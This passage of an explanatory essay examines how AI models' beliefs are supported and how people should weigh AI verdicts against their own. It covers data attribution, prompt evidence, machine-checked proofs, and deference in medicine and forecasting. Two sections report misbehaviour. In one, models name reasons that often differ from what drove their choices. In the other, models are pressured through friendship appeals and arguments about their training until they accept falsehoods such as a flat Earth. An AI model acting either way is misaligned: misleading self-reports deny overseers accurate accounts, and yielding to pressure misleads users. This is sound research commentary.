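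Many of the documents are only loosely related to the answer. On a relevance scale from 0 to 3, another language model gave the top document an average of 1.82 and the top five an average of 1.50. Liu and colleagues warn against treating the documents as causes of the answer or as evidence for it. A matching sentence might come from an unreliable website, and the answer might have been the same without it.

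To find out whether a document affected a model's answer, engineers could remove it from the training data and train the model again. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) explains that measuring the effect exactly requires this retraining, which is why researchers have developed ways to estimate it. The best-known are *influence functions*, which compare how training on the document and training on the answer would each change the model's parameters. If the two changes point in the same direction, training on the document should make the answer more probable.

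Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, applied a method of this kind to a model with 8 billion parameters and 160 billion tokens of training text. They also tested it on 5,415 facts, such as Carleton's location, by searching 19.6 million sentences from Wikipedia. They checked a sentence's influence by training the finished model on it for one more step and measuring how much the probability of the correct answer rose. Their method was best at finding influential sentences, but keyword search was better at finding sentences that stated the fact.

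Some of the influential texts stated the fact, while others only strengthened the model's expectations about common names or kinds of relation. For example, pages about other American colleges might make "the United States" a more probable answer without mentioning Carleton. Such pages are still evidence, though weak, just as the share of liver tumours that are malignant is evidence about one patient's tumour. Chang and colleagues found that the influential texts and the texts that state the fact overlapped more as models and training sets grew.

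The estimates are uncertain. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which the estimates only weakly matched what happened when researchers removed training texts or changed their importance. *Under the Influence* (2026) tests whether influence functions find the texts that contain a given fact or texts that share some other feature with the question.

*DebugLM* (2026) takes a different approach, in which engineers tag the training text by source so that the model learns to output a tag showing where an answer came from. A keyword search could not trace any of the short answers in one of the test collections. But the test questions were not in the training text, so a correct tag identifies the kind of source an answer draws on, not the document that supplied it.

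Even with a perfect list of influential documents, we would not know how much support they give. A hundred web pages may all have copied one page, as Tom's travel guides might have done, and together they would then give little more support than a single page.

### Asking for reasons and checking them

We can also ask the model why it gave an answer, but the reason it gives may not be what produced the answer. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, tested this by asking the model to choose between two options and name the attribute that mattered most. The options were, for example, two drugs that each had a low, medium or high level of efficacy, adherence, safety and durability. Neither option was better in every respect.

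For each model, Freedman and Toni fitted a simple rule to its choices in 400 problems and tested the rule on 100 others. The rule multiplies each difference between the options by a weight and adds the results. Suppose the weights are 1 for efficacy and 1.5 for safety and durability. Drug A is two levels better on efficacy and one level better on safety, while drug B is two levels better on durability. The total in A's favour is

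2 × 1 + 1 × 1.5 − 2 × 1.5 = 0.5,

which corresponds to a 62 per cent chance of choosing A. Efficacy contributes most to that choice, so Freedman and Toni would call it the driver. A model that chose A and named safety would count as giving the wrong reason.

The study tested four small models, each in two settings, on choices about drugs, public policies and software. The rule predicted 80.4 per cent of the models' choices, but the attribute a model named was the one that drove its choice in only 61.0 per cent of cases. Naming an attribute at random would be right about 25 per cent of the time, so the stated reasons carry some information.

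The gap between these two figures makes the models' reasons look worse than they are. When the rule predicts the wrong option, its driver supports that option, so a model that names a point in favour of its actual choice cannot match the driver. If models always name such a point, all the matches come from correctly predicted choices, and the match rate among those is 0.610/0.804, or about 76 per cent. Many of the other mismatches occurred when the two leading attributes were close. When Freedman and Toni used the driver of the actual choice instead, the stated reason differed from it in 42.0 per cent of cases in the quarter where these attributes were closest, but in only 11.0 per cent in the quarter where they were furthest apart.

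In 314 cases where the stated reason and the driver differed, removing the driver from the prompt changed the choice 59.2 per cent of the time, while removing the stated reason changed it 36.0 per cent of the time. Some of these changes may be noise, since two runs of the same problem, with the details in varying order, gave the same choice only about 73 per cent of the time. But noise should affect both figures, so the difference suggests that the rule often identified what influenced the choice better than the model's own report did.

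These tests concern what a choice is based on, which for a person would determine whether her belief is doxastically justified. They don't show whether the choice was well supported, because Freedman and Toni deliberately used problems with no correct answer. They also cannot explain why a model gives efficacy the weight it does, which depends on its training.

### Changing the evidence in the prompt

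If we control what a model reads, we can see how its confidence changes. In *From Evidence to Belief*, Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025) asked two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, questions with and without a passage to read. Both models are now old. The table gives GPT-3.5 Turbo's average stated confidence and its share of correct answers on school science questions and on arithmetic problems.

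| Passage in the prompt | Science: confidence | Science: correct | Arithmetic: confidence | Arithmetic: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.851 | 0.670 | 0.740 | 0.078 |
| Correct explanation | 0.943 | 0.841 | 0.998 | 0.951 |
| Passage for another question | 0.714 | 0.530 | 0.765 | 0.066 |
| Misinformation | 0.827 | 0.572 | 0.931 | 0.023 |

Correct explanations raised both confidence and accuracy, as they should. On the science questions, irrelevant passages lowered both, although irrelevant evidence should leave a credence unchanged. Passages from an entirely different field did less harm. Kim and colleagues conclude that the models only partly follow Bayesian principles.

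The results for misinformation are harder to interpret because the models stated their confidence in whatever answer they gave, and the passage could change that answer. Bayes' rule compares the probability of one claim before and after some evidence. With misleading arithmetic in the prompt, GPT-3.5 Turbo was almost always wrong, yet its average confidence rose from 0.740 to 0.931. If it had adopted the answer that the passage suggested, the increase would fit Bayes' rule, because a reader who trusted the passage should become more confident in that answer. To test whether the passage counted against the original answer, we would need the model's confidence in the original answer both with and without the passage, which would also give us a likelihood ratio.

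Kim and colleagues also varied the quality of the evidence, for example by attributing it to an authoritative source or to an anonymous online post. Stated confidence was higher when the evidence was stronger, but confidence measured from token probabilities was not. This supports Keeling and Street's doubts, because two measures of the same model's confidence responded differently to the same change.

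This method is the best of the four for finding out how a model uses evidence in its prompt, because the experimenter knows exactly what changed. It cannot show why the model was already 85 per cent confident about the science questions before it received a passage. That confidence came from training, and it might reflect good textbooks or a learned tendency to sound confident.

### Pressing a model to give up a belief

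A well-supported belief should survive pressure that contains no evidence against it. In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) tried to make models abandon five truths, including that the Earth is round, that the Moon landings happened and that 2 + 2 = 4. They tested eight models available in October 2025 and eight successors from February 2026, with five new conversations for each model and claim. After the models initially rejected the false claim, the researchers appealed to friendship and trust, argued that a model merely repeats its training data, or used the model's earlier concessions to argue against it.

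Every model eventually accepted a false claim or suspended judgment. All eight older models did so after appeals to trust alone. Some of the newer ones, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, did so only after longer arguments about how little a system trained on text can know.

Sokol and colleagues counted a model as giving way if it did so in at least one of the five conversations, and did not report how often it gave way. A model that gives way in only a tenth of conversations has a 41 per cent chance of doing so at least once in five (1 − 0.9⁵). They also tested neither people nor less central beliefs for comparison. The results therefore show that the beliefs could fail under pressure, but not that they were fragile or that a person would have done better.

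An appeal to friendship is not evidence about the shape of the Earth, so it leaves the support for the belief unchanged. If such an appeal changes a model's answer, the answer no longer reflects whatever evidence the model has. The arguments about training are different because they provide higher-order evidence, as the mathematician's colleagues did when they rejected her proof. But these users only asserted that the training data was bad, which is a poor reason to doubt that 2 + 2 = 4.

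The model may also have been playing along. Sokol and colleagues excluded answers that were openly hypothetical, but they accept that they could not rule out pretence in the rest. A model that never gave way would not necessarily have better evidence either, since a belief can be rigid without any evidence to support it.

### Answers that carry their own support

Sometimes a model can supply evidence with its answer. If the answer is only that 8,051 is not a prime number, we have to decide whether to trust the model. If the answer also includes the factorization 8,051 = 83 × 97, anyone can check it by multiplying, and it doesn't matter whether the model calculated the factors, remembered them or guessed.

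A machine-checked proof does the same for claims that are much harder to verify. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026) that the AI company Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP on 23 November, settling a problem open since the late 1970s. The result concerns the *permanent* of a square table of numbers, which resembles the better-known determinant but has no minus signs. For a table with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. There are efficient ways to calculate determinants of large tables. The proofs establish that, over ordinary numbers, no method using only additions and multiplications can calculate permanents efficiently, because the number of steps must grow faster than any fixed power of the table's size.

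Both proofs have versions in Lean, a language in which a program can check that each step follows from earlier steps and accepted axioms. To rely on such a proof, a reader has to trust the checking program and make sure that the formal statement means VP ≠ VNP. She doesn't need the model's training text, reasons or confidence. Since the axioms entail the theorem, no further evidence can lower its probability given those axioms.

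A model's machine-checkable proof can be shared in full with other agents, unlike the insight about free will that van Inwagen may have. Anyone who runs the checker has the same proof as the model, so the theorem is as well supported for them as for the model, whatever we decide about the model's beliefs.

Few questions have answers that a system can prove. A model that analyses a liver scan cannot prove that a tumour is malignant, but it can identify the features of the scan that favour that diagnosis. A doctor can check that those features are present, but she still has to judge how strongly they support the diagnosis.

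## Weighing a learned system's belief against a person's

The doctor who put the chance of a malignant tumour at 75 per cent had seen the same scan as the classifier and had also examined the patient. If both interpreted the scan correctly, her evidence included all of the classifier's, and she had no reason to move towards its 43 per cent. But a system trained on a million scans may interpret them much better than she does. If so, she still has the extra evidence from her examination, but the system gets more out of the scan, and she has to decide how far its estimate should change her own.

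### Replacing one's own reasons

*Preemption* means replacing one's own reasons with an authority's verdict instead of adding the verdict to them. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz developed the idea for practical authorities such as governments, and Linda Zagzebski applied it to belief. According to *Making sense of epistemic authority* (2025), her theory is that people should replace their evidence with the authority's testimony. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) formulates the same view for AI in order to argue against it. On this view, someone who recognises a system as an authority in some field should adopt its answer and stop counting their own reasons for or against it.

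The main argument for preemption appeals to the authority's track record:

1. The system is right more often than the user.
2. The user wants a true belief.
3. If she lets her own judgment affect the result, she will sometimes depart from the system's answer, and this will usually take her further from the truth.
4. So she should adopt the system's answer and ignore her own reasons.

Lange thinks the argument is especially attractive for AI. Some systems are very accurate in narrow fields, and they don't get tired. A user also loses nothing through preemption when she has no relevant reasons of her own, like a patient who cannot read a scan.

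### One reason among others

Lange raises three objections to preemption. Even a very accurate authority may lack a reason that the user has. A classifier that receives only a scan has no information about the patient's history, but a doctor impressed by its track record may assume that it has already taken the history into account. Preemption can also keep people who trust a bad authority from discovering their mistake, because they have given up all the reasons that could reveal it. Lange thinks this is worse with AI, because AI systems don't show hesitation or self-doubt. Finally, a human expert can usually explain a verdict, while many systems return only an answer, so a doctor who gives up her own reasons is left with none.

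The point about hesitation doesn't apply to every system. A classifier can indicate doubt with an output of 43 per cent, and if it is calibrated, that is the right amount of doubt. Language models will also explain their answers on request, although the reasons they give are often not what produced the answer. The objection about missing reasons is more serious, because a system that gets better at reading scans still lacks what a doctor felt with her fingers.

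On Lange's *total evidence view* of deference, the system's answer is one more reason, which the user combines with her own. She should normally defer to a system with a well-established advantage, but withhold or reconsider her deference in four situations:

- The question lies outside the field in which anyone has validated the system, for example because its developers tested it only on adults and the patient is a child.
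- There is evidence that the system is biased or keeps making the same errors.
- A comparably reliable person or system disagrees.
- The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not take into account.

Otherwise, Lange's rule is to defer to the system. This makes his view closer to preemption than you would expect from its name, since in ordinary cases the user's own reasons may not change her answer. Preemptionists can also accept the exceptions for untested questions, biased systems and conflicting authorities, because each gives the user a reason to doubt that this system is the authority to follow. The views differ most over a doctor who accepts the system's authority but has evidence the system doesn't have.

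A preemptionist can reply that doctors will very often believe they have noticed something the system missed. If they are less reliable than the system, combining their judgment with the system's lowers accuracy. Part of Lange's answer is that doctors who keep using their own judgment will keep their skills and be able to catch the system's errors. That is a good reason for a hospital to make doctors form their own opinions, but it doesn't affect which belief about today's patient is better supported.

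### What the doctor's opinion adds

Suppose a patient has an even chance of having a tumour before either assessment. A system then puts the probability at 0.9, and the doctor puts it at 0.3. Both are calibrated. The system always gives 0.9 or 0.1, so its verdict is right in 90 per cent of cases. The doctor always gives 0.7 or 0.3, so hers is right in 70 per cent.

Forecasters A and B had the same records for rain. As with their forecasts, the combined probability is 0.79 if the doctor's evidence and the system's are independent given whether there is a tumour. But if the doctor's evidence is only a noisy copy of the system's, as if she had seen the same scan on a faulty screen, the probability stays at 0.9.

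We can work out the cases in between from how often the two disagree. When two verdicts on a yes-or-no question differ, exactly one is right. The difference between the success rates is therefore the share of cases in which only the system is right, minus the share in which only the doctor is. If the system's success rate is a, the doctor's is b, and they disagree in a share d of cases, then

P(system is right | they disagree) = 1/2 + (a − b) / 2d.

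Here a − b is 0.2. The table gives the results for four relations between their errors.

| The doctor's opinion | Share of cases in which they disagree | System right when they disagree | Both right when they agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always a noisy copy of the system's | 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| A noisy copy in half of cases, independent in the rest | 0.295 | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| Always independent, given the truth | 0.34 | 0.79 | 0.95 |
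| Right whenever the system is wrong | 0.40 | 0.75 | 1.00 |

When a doctor and the system disagree, the system is more likely to be right, no matter how their evidence overlaps. So if the doctor knows only the two verdicts and the two success rates, the preemptionist is right that she should adopt the system's verdict. If she sided with herself in a random half of their disagreements, her success rate would be 80 per cent instead of the system's 90.

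However, the preemptionist is wrong about how confident the doctor should be. Suppose surgery is worthwhile only if the probability of a tumour is above 0.85. The doctor should operate if her opinion is a noisy copy of the system's, but order more tests if it is independent. Nobody can directly inspect how far her evidence overlaps with the system's, because neither can list everything behind their answer. But a hospital that knows both success rates can use the formula after counting how often the two disagree, even in cases where nobody learned the outcome.

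The doctor's evidence can also reverse the verdict if it is unusually strong. Suppose in one case she has a biopsy result and her credence in a tumour is 0.05. If her evidence is independent of the system's, the odds of a tumour are 9 × 1/19, which gives a probability of 0.32. Her 70 per cent success rate is the wrong figure here because it comes from cases where she had much weaker evidence. This supports the exception Lange makes for reasons that the system did not take into account, provided the doctor can recognise when her evidence is unusually strong.

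Overlap matters even more when a disease is rare. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) describes a disease that affects one person in a thousand. A doctor and a system each detect it in 70 per cent of sick people and wrongly report it in 1 per cent of healthy ones. One positive verdict raises the probability of disease to only 6.5 per cent, while two independent positives raise it to 83.1 per cent. If treatment requires a probability above one half, neither verdict alone justifies it, so a doctor who let the system's verdict replace her own would leave the patient untreated even when both were positive. But if the system had only repeated her evidence, 6.5 per cent would be correct.

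### How much information each contributes

*Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) measures what people and systems each contribute to a decision. The measure uses an ideal Bayesian who sees only the people's answers, for example, and knows how often each answer occurs with each outcome. The *information value* of the answers is how much better she can decide with them than with no information. Because she corrects the answers before using them, poor calibration does not lower their value.

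One application used data from 5,524 people who judged whether videos were genuine or faked. An AI model's predictions contained about 65 per cent of the available information value, and people's unaided answers contained about 15 per cent. People's final answers after seeing the model's predictions contained only about 30 per cent. The available information covers both sets of answers and seven features that researchers labelled by hand, such as blur, so the videos may have contained more.

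People who saw the predictions therefore passed on less than half of the information in them. They would have done better to copy the model, which supports the preemptionist's warning about half-measures. Guo and colleagues also cite a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, which found that teams of people and AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone.

People who copied the model would still have missed some information. Knowing whether a face flickered would have improved people's answers more than it improved the model's predictions, which suggests that the model had already made more use of flicker. The reverse was true of knowing whether the video showed someone with dark skin. So the people and the model seem to have relied on partly different evidence.

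Guo and colleagues applied the same framework to chest X-rays and found a clearer case for combining judgments. They compared five image models with radiologists' written reports, using the results of two blood tests as the ground truth. Every model provided information that the reports lacked, and vice versa, so relying on either source alone would have lost relevant evidence.

Guo and colleagues then tested whether it helps to show people where a model's information differs from theirs. They asked 421 people to guess house prices and then revise their guesses after seeing a model's prediction. Two models had similar average errors, around 14 per cent, but only one used two features that the researchers had made hard for people to interpret. Seeing that model's predictions reduced people's errors by 6.2 percentage points, slightly more than the 6.0 for the other model. Highlighting where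 that model had information that people's guesses lacked raised the reduction to 6.9 points, from 6.0 with no explanation. Knowing how a model's information overlaps with their own seems to help people, though not by much in this experiment.

### Counting shared evidence twice

People can also mistakenly treat a system's answer as independent of evidence they already have, which is called *correlation neglect*. In Amin and colleagues' model of its effects, a doctor and a system each estimate a quantity, such as how fast a tumour is growing, by averaging clues from a common pool. The *overlap* is the share of the system's clues that the doctor already has. The *precision* of an estimate is 1 divided by the variance of its error, so a more precise estimate has smaller errors.

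A doctor who ignores the overlap combines her prior opinion, her own estimate and the system's as if all three were independent. Let s be the system's precision, λ the overlap and T the sum of the three precisions. Her expected squared error is then

1/T + 2λs/T².

The first term is the error she would have if the sources were independent, and the second is the error added by the overlap. Suppose her prior opinion and her own estimate each have a precision of 1, and she already has two thirds of the system's clues. The table gives the expected squared error for systems of three different precisions.

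| System's precision | Doctor alone | System alone | Doctor who ignores the overlap | Doctor who allows for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| 1.25 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.43 |

A doctor who ignores the overlap does slightly worse with the weakest system, because counting shared clues twice hurts her more than the new clues help. The middle system helps her. With the strongest, she would do better to adopt its estimate unchanged than to combine it with her own. But a doctor who allows for the overlap does best in every row, so preemption here only remedies a mistake that the first doctor could in principle correct.

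In general, if the doctor already has less than half of the system's clues, any system improves her estimates, even if she ignores the overlap. If she has more than half and ignores the overlap, a weak system makes her estimates worse. With the precisions in the example, once the overlap exceeds 0.75, a doctor who ignores it never does better than the better of the two alone.

Amin and colleagues conclude that if people keep neglecting correlation, systems will inevitably become good enough to do better alone. This doesn't quite follow from their model, because a system's precision may stop rising before that point if most of the useful clues come from examining patients and never enter a database. The researchers also assume that people know how reliable each source is and misjudge only the overlap. Doctors may misjudge both, and Amin and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which AI predictions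 made radiologists' diagnoses worse in some circumstances.

### When a person's numbers are too extreme

Pooling the doctor's 0.3 with the system's 0.9 gave the right answer only because both were calibrated, and people often are not. In *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026), 300 novices estimated the probability that images of white blood cells showed *blasts*, immature cells that can be a sign of cancer. At first, they classified about 70 per cent of the cells correctly, yet almost half of their estimates were at most 10 per cent or at least 90 per cent. On the curves the researchers fitted to these estimates, cells given a 5 per cent probability of being blasts were blasts nearly a third of the time.

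Such errors matter when we combine a person's opinion with a system's. If we took a novice's 0.05 at face value, it would lower a system's 0.9 to 0.32, as the doctor's biopsy did. If we corrected the novice's estimate first, the combined probability would be about 0.81. The participants were not doctors, but the calculation shows why we need a person's track record to judge how much weight to give their confident objection to a system's answer.

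The experiment then tested whether people could learn better calibration from a classifier that was 94 per cent accurate. In a practice phase, participants saw the classifier's output after each of their own estimates. One group saw its original probabilities, which were less certain than its accuracy warranted, another saw a corrected, more certain version, and a third saw only the predicted category. In a final test without the classifier, only the group that saw the original probabilities was better calibrated. The calibration part of their Brier score fell from about 0.06 to 0.04, and when they stated a probability of 5 per cent, the actual frequency was now about 17 per cent.

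That group did not improve more than the others at telling blasts from other cells. They had learned to be less certain in general without learning which cells to be uncertain about. So working with a system can change what a person's stated confidence means without giving her better information. A hospital that measures its doctors' calibration before introducing a system should therefore measure it again afterwards.

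### Forecasting contests

Forecasting allows a more direct comparison, because people and systems answer the same questions and their answers can later be checked against the outcomes. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports on the newest large contest, held on the forecasting site Metaculus. A team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI forecasting programs by an average of 0.26 points per question, a lead that chance could easily explain (p = 0.935). The professionals had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026.

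Four of the ten professionals in the summer contest still beat every program, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring. But *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reported that an AI had won the site's seasonal cup for the first time.

Another comparison uses *superforecasters*, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. In *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, the Forecasting Research Institute found that the accuracy of several AI systems was statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters. The superforecasters had last made predictions for this test in 2024, so the institute had to extrapolate to compare them with systems answering newer questions.

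Near-equal scores undermine the track-record argument because neither people nor systems are clearly more reliable. The scores also don't measure how much the two rely on the same information, which affects how much combining their forecasts would help.

Combining a source's judgments with those of a less accurate source can improve accuracy. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes an AI system that was slightly less accurate than the prices on a prediction market, where people bet on future events. Combining the system's forecasts with the market's still gave better results than the market alone.

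Adding weaker sources can make a combined judgment worse. In Wilson's results, a team of all 274 AI programs finished 12 points per question behind the professionals, while the ten best programs were almost level with them. Whether a weaker source helps depends on how much new information it has and how much weight it gets. A person who cannot estimate either is safer following the better source.

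### Whether a system can be an expert

The case for preemption relies on treating a system as an authority, and some philosophers deny that it can be one in the full sense. In *Experts or Authorities?*, Ferrario, Termine and Facchini (2024) argue that expertise requires understanding and intellectual abilities that AI systems lack. They hold that a person who successfully makes a system part of her own thinking can form a "hybrid" agent with it, which can be both an expert and an authority. A system alone can have only weak authority, and only in some contexts, according to *New Publication*, a summary of the paper by the Institute of Biomedical Ethics and History of Medicine.

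How to weigh a learned system's belief against a person's depends partly on what we mean by "expert" and "authority". Lange distinguishes an expert, who must know more about a field than most people, from an authority, who need only be in a much better position than a particular person. A medical student could then be an authority for her grandfather without being an expert. On some accounts, an authority must also have beliefs and be able to give reasons for them. Lange rejects this requirement because he finds it intuitive that some AI systems already serve as authorities. This intuition will not persuade anyone who thinks people merely rely on such systems, as they rely on a thermometer.

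Boisseau (2026) criticizes the analogy between AI and human experts. Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, reply that the analogy was meant to show only that AI can be a source of authority and trust, not that it is an expert. They add that AI may be a new case in which something can be both a scientific instrument and an expert. Duede also thinks that AI shares features with both, but argues that scientists' justification for relying on deep learning cannot be reduced to their justification for relying on instruments or experts.

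The dispute has little effect on how strongly a system's output supports a claim. A thermometer's reading is evidence of a fever even though the thermometer is not an expert. If a system flags a tumour in 90 per cent of patients who have one and 10 per cent of those who don't, a positive result has a likelihood ratio of 9 whether or not the system understands what a tumour is. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) similarly defines epistemic AI agents by what they do and leaves open whether they have justified beliefs.

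Expertise matters more when we ask whether a doctor has a duty to defer to the system, or whether the system itself has a belief that its evidence could support. Expertise can also matter indirectly if systems without understanding fail more often in unfamiliar cases. A likelihood ratio of 9 measured on adults might then be much too high for a child. But a hospital can test this by measuring the system's error rates on children, without deciding whether to call it an expert.
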